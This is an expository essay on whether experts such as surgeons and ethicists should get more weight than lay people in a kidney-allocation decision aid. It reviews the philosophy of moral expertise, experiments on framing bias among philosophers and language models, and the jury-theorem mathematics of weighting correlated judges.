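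But people who share the same common-sense morality can differ in how well they reason from it, just as nearly everyone can add but some people are much better at accounts. Most of us accept that we should help those in greatest need and not waste what is scarce, but these maxims conflict when the sickest patient would get the fewest years from a kidney. Priaulx and colleagues report that Archard himself allows that philosophers may be experts "in a limited sense". They also describe a stronger objection by Christopher Cowley, who says that a philosopher deciding which of two considerations matters more has to rely on intuition, "like everyone else". If Cowley is right, philosophical training might help a person set out the conflict between need and waste but not resolve it.

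Archard's other objection is that philosophers shouldn't want people to defer to them, even if they are experts, because deference conflicts with people's autonomy and with democracy, in which citizens are supposed to make up their own minds. He wants philosophers to advise and "coach" the public, so that people see for themselves why one judgment is better than another. By contrast, an aid that gives ethicists extra votes changes the recommendation without giving the lay respondents, whose votes now count for less, any argument they could accept or reject. How much that matters depends partly on what entitles the public to a say, which is a separate question from who is right.

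Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality. He also writes that others should follow moral philosophers' advice, although Priaulx and colleagues point out that he admits he gives no specific argument for this. In *On Moral Experts*, presented at an Oxford seminar, he took the more cautious view that *some* moral philosophers can be considered experts. This view is easier to believe but less useful to someone building a decision aid, who would have to find out which philosophers qualify.

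*The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* also replies to Archard and Cowley. It argues that bioethicists' moral opinions are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, but that this expertise is useful only in a fairly limited class of cases. On this view, a builder could not give ethicists the same extra weight on every question. Before giving them extra weight on how to choose between kidney patients, she would have to decide whether that choice belongs to the class.

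### Strong and weak moral experts

Much of this dispute is about what an expert is supposed to be good at. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes two kinds of moral expert:

- A *strong moral expert* knows the correct moral position, or at least reliably believes it. She can also reliably work out what follows from it and the relevant facts.
- A *weak moral expert* knows several moral positions that might be correct. She can reliably work out what follows from each of them and the relevant facts, but she doesn't know which position is correct.

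The difference resembles the one between sound and valid arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The argument "Nobody who caused his own illness should get a kidney; this man caused his own illness; so he should not get one" is valid, but it is sound only if its harsh first premise is true.

Mintz-Woo argues that moral philosophers are weak experts, without assuming that they are strong ones. A lay respondent might want past drinking to count against a patient because she thinks people should bear the consequences of illnesses they bring on themselves. A weak expert could show her what this view commits her to by pointing out that the same principle would count against a keen runner who damaged his kidneys by taking too many painkillers. It is then up to her whether to accept this, give up the principle, or find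 a relevant difference between the runner and the drinker.

There is some evidence that philosophers reason well. Mintz-Woo cites work by Prinzing and Vazquez, who found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. In an earlier review of the research, they could not determine whether philosophy improves people's reasoning or attracts people who already reason well. The difference matters to a university, but a hospital that needs people to check arguments can use good reasoners however they acquired the skill.

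A strong expert's verdict would deserve more weight than a lay person's, and how much more would depend on how much more reliable she is. Weak expertise alone doesn't justify extra weight, since two weak experts could agree on everything that follows from each position and still choose opposite patients. It would justify a large say in choosing which arguments all the respondents see and in judging whether those arguments are valid. Mintz-Woo proposes a similar division of labour for public debate, in which philosophers work out what different moral theories imply and the public decides which theory, with all its implications, is most acceptable. He is writing about how individuals form their beliefs and proposes no rule for combining votes, but the idea suits a decision aid well.

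The two kinds may be hard to separate, however. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues against the common view that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. If they understand the problems better, they should also be better judges, all else being equal. This seems right where people go wrong by overlooking something. A respondent who hadn't thought of the runner may well make a better judgment about the drinker once she has. But good reasoning from a bad premise can take a person further from the truth. Someone who thinks that poor people's lives matter less will do more harm if he applies the idea consistently. Understanding makes people more reliable only if they start from reasonably good moral views, and experts and lay people may differ in their starting views too.

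### Identifying experts without an answer key

Even if strong moral experts exist, a builder has to find them. Philosophers call this difficulty the *credentials problem*, and Michael Cholbi has pressed it. Moral judges have no track record like a weather forecaster's, so, as Mintz-Woo points out, even if one group reached the right moral beliefs more often, there would be no generally reliable way to tell which group.

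Lohmar reports that Sarah McGrath defines a moral expert, roughly, as someone significantly more reliable about morality than most people, and that she also considers whether an expert must reach some high absolute standard. Applying either test would require a list of correct answers, and if the hospital had such a list for kidney patients, it wouldn't need experts. A builder who used her own moral views as the list would be giving extra weight to people who agree with her.

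McGrath also distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. If a surgeon thinks a transplant would be wrong, and you accept her view because she knows the patient is too frail to survive it, your deference is impure, since it depends on her medical knowledge. It would be pure if you already knew all the medical facts and still deferred to her. Once everyone has the same information, any remaining deference is pure, and medical qualifications give little reason for it.

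Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Colleagues do tell them when they have overlooked a case or contradicted themselves, which could make them more careful. But if their colleagues share a mistaken assumption with them, they may never hear about it, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about rain will find out even if every other forecaster made the same mistake.

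A builder could also test respondents on cases that nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether a surgeon may sell a place on the waiting list. Respondents who get these wrong are probably careless or have very unusual values. Surgeons, ethicists and most lay people would presumably all pass, so the test would not show which of them to trust on whether a patient's past drinking should matter.

### Perceived expertise

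Another substitute is to ask people whose moral advice they think is best. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred Americans rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and, on average, found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality with no significant difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

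The raters had no answers to check the advice against either, so ratings like these don't show that a builder should give GPT-4o more weight than Appiah. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone who reads a dilemma quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about long and hard. A rater may also prefer advice because it is clear, warm or close to what she already believed. One reply to an earlier comparison of this kind, which used answers by undergraduates, is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*.

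Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed some of these worries. They gave an older model, GPT-4, one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that the two sets of advice would read alike, and used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. They recruited an ethics panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions, along with MBA students and people from an online survey site. When participants chose the more useful advice without knowing its source, they picked the model's 57 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for the online participants, 55.5 percent for the ethics panel and 51.3 percent for the MBA students.

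Only 11 members of the panel took part in that comparison, so their figure is very uncertain. Even a larger panel's ratings would show only what ethics experts find useful, and using them to identify reliable advisers would assume that the panel is reliable. The study also shows that a label can affect people's opinions of the same advice. In a later experiment with 642 people, 53.2 percent preferred the human's advice when they knew who had written it, but only 46.3 percent did when the source was hidden. A builder who asked the public to rate surgeons and bus drivers as moral advisers might likewise be measuring respect for surgeons.

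People can also prefer a model's advice without sharing its moral judgments. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared moral ratings by GPT-4o and an older model with average ratings from 940 people. ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. It tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

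### Order and wording

Researchers can look for signs of unreliable moral judgment even without an agreed set of correct answers. If a person's judgment changes with something that makes no moral difference, such as the order of the questions, she can't be right both times. If experts are better judges than lay people, their answers should presumably change less.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups on familiar kinds of moral puzzle. The order of the cases affected all the groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. For example, 62 or 46 percent of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order of the cases. This doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side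 effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then gave philosophers a better chance to do well in a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person (Switch). In the other, he either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar (Push) or drops a person into its path through a trapdoor (Drop).

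Of those who saw Switch and Push, 24 percent rated the two the same when they read Switch first, and 45 percent when they read Push first. The researchers found no significant evidence that the order affected philosophers less than the others. Among 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated Switch the same as Push or Drop when Switch came first, and 56 percent when it came second. That was a bigger shift than among the other philosophers, but with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

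The same people also answered a question about risk. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. The shares who chose the risky programme in the first case they saw, which for some was a similar choice about a nuclear accident, were:

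| Participants | Wording about deaths | Wording about people saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The philosophers' difference was a little larger, though not significantly so. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and told them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the wording and the order still affected them just as much. The researchers also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who said they had expertise on these issues or had held stable opinions about them beforehand.

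These figures also show why the credentials problem is hard to avoid. If the risky programme is the right choice under either wording, 55.5 percent of the philosophers and 63 percent of the other academics chose correctly, averaged over the two versions. If the safe programme is right, 44.5 percent of the philosophers and 37 percent of the others did. The experiment limits how reliable either group can have been, but we can't say which group did better without deciding which programme is right. Perhaps neither programme is better, since both would save 200 people on average. In that case nobody chose wrongly, though it is still hard to see why the wording should determine which programme to choose.

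In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers a well-known story in which a captain is about to shoot 20 villagers but will free 19 of them if a visitor kills one himself. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was a man called Jim. Among the undergraduates, 19 percent of those who read about themselves thought they would be obliged to shoot, and 53 percent of those who read about Jim thought he would be. Among the philosophers, the figures were 36 percent and 9 percent. Both groups seemed to apply a double standard, but in opposite directions. A second experiment, with 49 philosophers and the case of the diverted trolley, showed the same reversal when compared with earlier results from undergraduates.

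The study by Tobia and colleagues used small samples, and its result has not held up well. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested lay people and expert moral philosophers for five biases, including a difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge someone else. They conclude that this difference probably doesn't exist in either group, and mention another failed attempt to reproduce it. Builders should not use the Tobia study as evidence that philosophers are biased in a special way.

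Horvath and Wiegmann found that, across all five scenarios combined, wording affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but not significantly so. The philosophers did best on a scenario in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers so that it kills a fisherman instead. Lay people's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue or the fisherman's death, while the philosophers' answers did not. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers accepted that the shark result would not be significant if they corrected for testing several biases, but said they would bet on it holding up. Wording also clearly affected the philosophers when the choice was between a safe and a risky programme.

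Moral philosophers may resist some biases slightly better than lay people do, but nobody has found an advantage as large as the one chess masters have over beginners. The experiments cover only a few kinds of mistake, mostly in artificial stories, and they don't show whether philosophers judge better when order and wording play no part. They also did not test surgeons, who make real decisions, though such experience doesn't guarantee protection from bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which the wording of the disease case affected intelligence analysts more than it affected college students.

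Builders of an aid can deal with these particular biases fairly easily by randomizing the order and wording for each respondent, so that the effects roughly cancel out across each group. They should do this for both experts and lay people, since there is little evidence that experts need it less.

### Philosophers disagree with each other

Philosophers also disagree with one another despite having much the same information. Mintz-Woo makes this point with the PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about the main questions in their field. In the 2020 survey, about a third favoured each of three families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and rights; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a good person would do. If at most one of these is correct, most philosophers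 favour a mistaken theory.

Philosophers who hold different theories can still agree about cases, so they may be more reliable about who should get a kidney than about which theory is right. When they disagree about a case, that limits how reliable they can be as a group. If 60 percent of ethicists would count past drinking against a patient and 40 percent would not, at most 60 percent of them are right. This makes it implausible that nearly all of them are strong experts on that question. It doesn't show that they are no better than the public, because disagreement among lay people limits the public's reliability in the same way.

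A builder who wants to rely on ethicists has to decide what to do when they disagree. MedEthEx, an early program that advised on medical dilemmas, learned from the verdicts of a single medical ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the program needed one definite answer to each training case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Its advice approximated what that ethicist would have said. That would be ideal if she were known to be a strong expert, but otherwise it gives one person all the weight just because she happened to train the program.

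### Noticing what matters

Most of these experiments used short stories with no irrelevant details. Real cases are messier, and an expert might be better at noticing what matters in them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Discerning What Matters* by comparing lay people and philosophers with six language models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

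In their first experiment, the models and lay people identified the morally relevant features of 12 published dilemmas, said how important each feature was and why, reached a conclusion, and named any further information they would need. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than the lay people at any of these tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

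In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words such as "steal". They also added answers from nine professional philosophers, and 586 new people compared the answers. This time three of the models were significantly worse than the lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated score implying that people would prefer its answer to the lay one about 41 percent of the time. These figures are a poor guide to what a current model would identify.

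The philosophers did not do significantly better than the lay people at any of the five tasks. Their best result was for reaching clear conclusions, where their score implies that people would prefer a philosopher's answer to a lay person's about 52 or 53 percent of the time. Kilov and colleagues had expected the philosophers to do better.

This result does not prove that training makes no difference. The researchers collected several answers from each group for every story and used the best one, judging partly by how extensive and persuasive its reasons were. They therefore compared good lay answers with good philosophers' answers, and a typical lay person may do worse. Members of the public judged the selected answers, so the study measured perceived skill, as the studies of newspaper advice did. Lay judges might not notice, or might not like, what makes a philosopher's answer better. The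 researchers also planned the study to detect differences of about 60 to 40, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

If a few lay people notice as much as philosophers do, the builders of a decision aid could collect the features that lay people mention in messy cases and show everyone the full list. Everyone could then use what the most observant respondents noticed, without anyone having to identify those respondents.

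### Which advantages would survive equal information

Experts could still have all the advantages that Singer and Lohmar describe after lay people get a factual briefing, but builders can give lay people several of them too. They can pay lay people to spend an afternoon on 20 cases instead of ten minutes. They can add the best arguments on each side to the briefing, including awkward comparisons like the one with the runner, and let ethicists check that the arguments are valid. Lay people would then have much of what Lohmar gave his average person.

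Consistency is harder to share but fairly easy to measure. Someone who prefers patient A to B, B to C, and C to A has circular preferences. Three choices among three patients can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a person choosing by coin flip would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The 28 pairs that Freedman and colleagues showed each respondent contain 56 such trios, and coin flips would make about 14 of them circular. A respondent with one or two circles has fairly stable priorities, while one with 13 is barely more consistent than chance.

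A builder could reasonably give less weight to the second respondent, whether he is a surgeon or a bus driver. But she should not treat a perfect consistency score as a sign of wisdom, since someone who always gave the kidney to the heavier drinker would also get one. A thoughtful person may also give a few circular rankings because she finds some patients almost equally deserving. Consistency is best used to filter out careless answers.

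Practical experience that a briefing can't convey would still justify giving extra weight to the moral judgments of people who have it, on questions where it is relevant. That would include patients and carers as well as professionals.

The remaining possibility is that some people are better at deciding how much each consideration matters, even when everyone has the same facts, arguments and time. This is the strong form of expertise that would justify giving each expert's judgment extra weight. The experiments don't rule it out, but they give little reason to think philosophers have much more of it than other people. None of the experiments tested surgeons, so they give no reason to think surgeons do.

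The argument for giving equally informed lay people and experts equal weight is much stronger if the lay people have also heard the relevant moral arguments and had enough time to think about them. A hospital that can't afford to provide both has a reason to give some extra weight to ethicists who have studied the question, but not to ethicists who have worked only on other questions.

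## How large a weight greater reliability would justify

A hospital might conclude that ethicists who have studied past drinking for years are somewhat more likely to judge it correctly than lay people who have spent an afternoon on it. To give the ethicists extra weight, the aid's builders would have to put a number on that difference. In the example with 50 transplant professionals and 950 lay people, the aid recommends patient A only if each professional counts as much as about 6.3 lay people. Mathematicians have built on a theorem about juries to work out how much weight a more reliable judge should get.

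### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same reliability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Condorcet proved that if *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right when the group is very large.

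If three people each have a reliability of 0.6, the majority is right when all three are right (0.6³) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), which happens 64.8 percent of the time. With nine such people, the majority would be right about 73 percent of the time, and with 101, about 98 percent. Even with 950 people whose reliability is 0.52, barely better than chance, the majority would be right about 89 percent of the time. But if each of the 101 people had a reliability of 0.4, the majority would be right only about 2 percent of the time.

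The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, and not everyone thinks moral questions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that the answer need only be correct in a modest sense. For example, it could follow from shared principles that the society had developed before the vote.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest the alternative of counting as correct whatever the majority of an infinitely large voting population would choose. If that population is the public, a surgeon would deserve extra weight only for predicting public opinion better than a member of the public does, and few people who want to give surgeons extra weight have that in mind.

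### Log-odds weights

Condorcet's voters are all equally reliable. Shapley and Grofman, and before them Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out what to do when they are not. Suppose that before anyone votes, patients A and B are equally likely to be the right choice. A vote for A by someone with reliability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. If errors are independent, the builder can multiply these factors together for the whole group. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each person's vote should have a weight of

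log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The patient with the larger total is more likely to be the right choice, and no other way of combining the votes is right more often. Someone with a reliability of 0.5 gets no weight, since their votes are right no more often than a coin flip. If someone's reliability is below 0.5, their weight is negative, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

A judgment from a professional with a reliability of 0.70 multiplies the odds that the chosen option is right by 2.33, and one from a lay person with a reliability of 0.60 multiplies them by 1.5. The ratio of the logarithms is about 2.1, so the professional's judgment carries about 2.1 times the weight of the lay person's. If she chooses A and two lay people choose B, she just outweighs them, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

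Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members of reliability 0.9 and three of reliability 0.6. One of the best members deciding alone would be right 90 percent of the time, and a simple majority of the five 87.7 percent. With suitable weights, the group would be right 92.7 percent of the time. Under those weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. So a hospital that trusted its experts this much would still have reason to count the judgments of less reliable people.

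Moderate differences in reliability may not call for unequal votes. In another of their examples, three people have reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the group does best to let the third decide alone. If the first person improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions under which the log-odds weights lead to the same decisions as one person, one vote.

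People who are equally reliable get the same log-odds weight, whatever their job. This is the formal core of the equal-information argument, which says that informed lay people's judgments should count as much as experts' if the two groups are equally reliable. But the result holds only if, as Nitzan and Paroush assumed, everyone has the same objective and people differ only in their ability to find the best way to achieve it. A surgeon who asks which kidney will last longest and a lay person who asks what is fair to the patients' children are answering different questions, and the theorem gives no weights for combining their answers.

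### How reliable the professionals would have to be

With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, a professional is worth only 2.1 lay people. That is well short of the 6.3 that A needs, so the aid recommends B. The professionals' reliability would have to be much higher, unless lay people are close to guessing:

| Reliability of each lay person | Reliability each professional needs for A to win |
|---|---|
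| 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | 0.98 |

For reliabilities near one half, the log-odds weight is roughly proportional to how far a person's reliability exceeds one half. A professional at 0.62 exceeds it by 12 points and a lay person at 0.52 by 2, so the professional is worth about six lay people. This 10-point gap is enough to change the recommendation, whereas at a lay reliability of 0.60 even a 30-point gap is not. Anyone who uses this theorem to defend extra weight for experts therefore has to say how reliable each group is, not only that experts are more reliable.

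The same calculation also shows that something is wrong with the assumptions. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the odds in favour of B would be more than ten thousand billion billion to one. No survey of 1,000 people could justify such confidence about a moral question. The votes are also nearly impossible under these assumptions. If B were the right choice, we would expect about 15 of the 50 professionals to choose A by mistake, but 40 did. If A were right, we would expect about 570 of the lay people to choose A, but only 380 did. The members of at least one group must be making the same mistake.

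### When people make the same mistakes

Voting in secret does not make errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same way of thinking about a problem. Surgeons learn from the same textbooks and colleagues. Lay people watch the same television dramas about transplants, and all 950 of them read the same briefing.

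Lay people might have a reliability of 0.7 in three quarters of cases and only 0.3 in the other quarter, where a widely shared prejudice misleads them. Each person would still be right 60 percent of the time on average. But a very large crowd would be right only 75 percent of the time, because it would get nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. Adding more lay people from the same population would not help.

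Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r* between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. If *n* people each have errors with variance *v*, the variance of their average is

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the same as the variance for a smaller number of independent people, namely

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

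As the number of judges *n* grows, the number of independent judges they are worth approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges, and never exceeds it. If *r* is 0.1, no crowd is worth more than ten independent judges. For two people with a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one is right, the other's chance of being right rises from 60 to 64 percent. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found similarly low limits for estimates with correlated errors.

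Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, while Kohli predicted roughly 94 percent for independent judges. Human answers to the same kinds of question were less correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. People's judgments about kidney patients may be more or less correlated than that, but 0.1 is a reasonable value to try.

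### Equal reliability without equal votes

With a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between the groups, the 950 lay people count as 950/95.9, or about 9.9, independent judges, and the 50 professionals count as 50/5.9, or about 8.5. If everyone is equally reliable, the best weights for the two groups' averages are proportional to these numbers, so the professionals get about 46 percent of the total weight. Support for A is then about 58 percent, and the aid recommends A. Each professional counts as much as about 16 lay people, even though professionals are no more reliable in this example.

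Equal reliability therefore doesn't guarantee equal weight per person, as the equal-information argument concludes. The 900 extra lay people add very little because they mostly repeat the mistakes of the first 50. Even a correlation of 0.01 within each group would be enough for A to win.

This result depends on the assumption that professionals and lay people make unrelated mistakes. In practice they live in the same society and probably share some prejudices, for instance about people who drink. If errors are also correlated between the groups, the best weights change:

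| Correlation between the groups | Professionals' group weight | Support for A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 58% | A |
| 0.05 | 43% | 57% | A |
| 0.09 | 28% | 51% | A |
| 0.10 | 5% | 42% | B |

In the last row, a surgeon's errors are as closely related to a bus driver's as to another surgeon's, so the two groups are effectively one group of 1,000 people and the best rule is again one person, one vote. In the other rows, professionals get extra weight per person because their mistakes differ from those of the lay majority. A hospital would have the same reason to give extra weight to 50 dialysis patients or 50 nurses, if they make different mistakes from everyone else. Giving both groups the same briefing makes their mistakes more alike, because both will go wrong where the briefing is misleading. To that extent, it brings the best weights closer to one person, one vote.

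Medical training might also make the professionals' errors more correlated than lay people's. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 50 professionals would be worth only 3.2 independent judges, their group weight would fall to about 24 percent, and, with no correlation between the groups, B would narrowly win. The builders can't estimate these correlations from the votes alone, because surgeons who agree may share either a mistake or an insight, and the builders would need the correct answers to tell which.

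Shapley and Grofman suggest treating groups of like-minded voters as blocs. The builder finds the best voting rule inside each bloc, then gives the bloc a log-odds weight based on its overall reliability. With only two blocs, the more reliable one always wins. If all 1,000 people are equally reliable, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between them, the lay bloc would probably be slightly more reliable, and the aid would recommend B. Averaging the two groups leads to A because the experts' 80 percent majority for A is more one-sided than the lay group's 60 percent majority for B. Bloc voting ignores the size of each majority, so a builder with only two groups would do better to keep the percentages.

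A less reliable judge can sometimes improve a panel by making different mistakes from the other members. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) studied panels of five and seven language models chosen for their individual accuracy. They replaced up to two of the most accurate models in each panel with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different errors. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Similarly, a committee of five surgeons might improve if a dialysis patient replaced one of them, even if the patient alone were somewhat less reliable.

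Li and colleagues also found that a panel's effective size depends on its purpose. Their 32 models were worth only about two independent votes for getting the right answer, and between 2.3 and 3.8 human answers for reproducing how human opinion was divided. Likewise, 950 lay people may be worth only ten independent judges of who should get the kidney, but a random sample of 950 still shows what the public thinks much better than a sample of ten.

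### Test questions with known answers

All these calculations require estimates of reliability. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known method for estimating the reliability of experts on technical risks. The experts first answer test questions to which the researchers know the answers. A surgeon might estimate what share of the kidneys transplanted at a certain hospital ten years ago still worked after five years, giving a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

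Cooke's method scores her in two ways. Her calibration score is high if her ranges contain the true figure about as often as they should. If six of her ten ranges miss it, she is overconfident and her score is very low. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a set level. The researchers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions they set out to study.

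Moral judgments can't be scored against known correct answers. A hospital could test surgeons and lay people on how long transplanted kidneys last, but this would mainly measure knowledge that lay people could get from a briefing.

Shapley and Grofman suggest that people could rate one another's competence when there is no track record. A computer can combine the ratings by recalculating them until they stop changing. Shapley and Grofman acknowledge that the result measures *perceived* competence. Ratings might be useful inside a small ethics committee whose members have watched each other reason for years, but not among 1,000 strangers.

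### Reliability inferred from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their example was patient records, where several observers may record the same thing differently. The method starts with a guess at each correct answer, such as the majority's choice. It estimates each person's error rate by comparing their answers with these guesses, then makes new guesses that give more weight to people with lower estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

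This can work well when there are facts to find. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, use it to combine anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates five expert and seven mediocre annotators sorting products into categories. Dawid and Skene's method was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, while simply weighting each annotator by reliability made almost no difference.

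For moral questions, the main weakness of the method is that it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Consider 100 kidney cases with invented numbers. In each case, 80 percent of the professionals choose the patient their group prefers, and 60 percent of the lay people choose the patient theirs prefers. The two groups prefer the same patient in 70 cases and different patients in the other 30. How reliable everyone looks depends on whose answers the builder treats as correct:

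| Answers treated as correct | Reliability of a professional | Reliability of a lay person | Lay people one professional is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of all 1,000 people | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| The majority of professionals | 0.80 | 0.54 | 8.6 |

The weight in each row leads back to the answers that row assumed. If a professional counts as much as 1.2 lay people, the lay majority wins all 30 disputed cases, as the first row assumed. If she counts as much as 8.6, the professionals win them all. Dawid and Skene's method would choose the first row, because its answers better fit the choices of the 950 lay people. If the builders had surveyed 950 professionals and 50 lay people, the method would have chosen the professionals' answers. The reliability it estimates therefore depends on how many of each group the builders recruited.

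The choices alone can't show that people are usually right. If 60 percent of people choose B in a typical case, the data fit equally well whether people are right 60 percent of the time or wrong 60 percent of the time. Pullin and colleagues therefore start from a weak assumption that raters do better than a coin flip. That is sensible for anaesthetists, but for a disputed moral question it assumes part of what the builder wanted to find out.

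Researchers have nevertheless applied such methods to morality. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) used a version of Dawid and Skene's model to produce "ground truth" labels from annotators who disagreed about the moral content of tweets and online comments. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* used a related method on language models' judgments of 42,501 social dilemmas. The researchers doubted that such dilemmas have objectively correct answers and put "coherence over correctness", so they counted a model as reliable if its scores fitted the consensus. They then adjusted models that strayed too far from it. If only one model had correctly judged an act wrong, it would have lost influence and might have been adjusted to agree with the others.

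The method has two further problems that could affect a kidney aid. One is correlated errors. In one of Kohli's tests, the method was slightly less accurate than a majority vote (70.7 against 72.0 percent). The other is that people may be good at different things, which a single reliability score for each person would hide. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of workers, each expert on a different type of item. As the number of items grows, the error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially, while that of Dawid and Skene's method falls much more slowly. Surgeons and parents might be two such groups if surgeons judge better how much a patient's frailty matters and parents judge better how much having small children does.

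### Why equal weights often do well in forecasting

Economists who combine forecasts eventually learn what inflation or unemployment turned out to be, so they can calculate which weights would have worked best in the past. Yet a plain average of the forecasts often predicts later outcomes at least as well as an average that uses those weights. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle.

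Much of the explanation is that the weights are estimates and can be badly wrong. Suppose everyone has a reliability of 0.6 and a builder tests each person on 20 questions. By luck, one person gets 14 right and another gets 12. The builder would estimate their reliabilities at 0.70 and 0.60 and give the first person 2.1 times the weight of the second, although they are equally reliable. Two such people will differ by at least two answers more often than not. A forecaster who did well in the past may also do worse when the economy changes.

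Cooke's weights have often done better than equal weights, though by less when researchers test them on questions they did not use to set the weights. Equal weights are therefore not always best when there are answers to check against. But they are hard to beat when differences in reliability are small or the evidence about those differences is poor, and for moral judgments that evidence is very poor.

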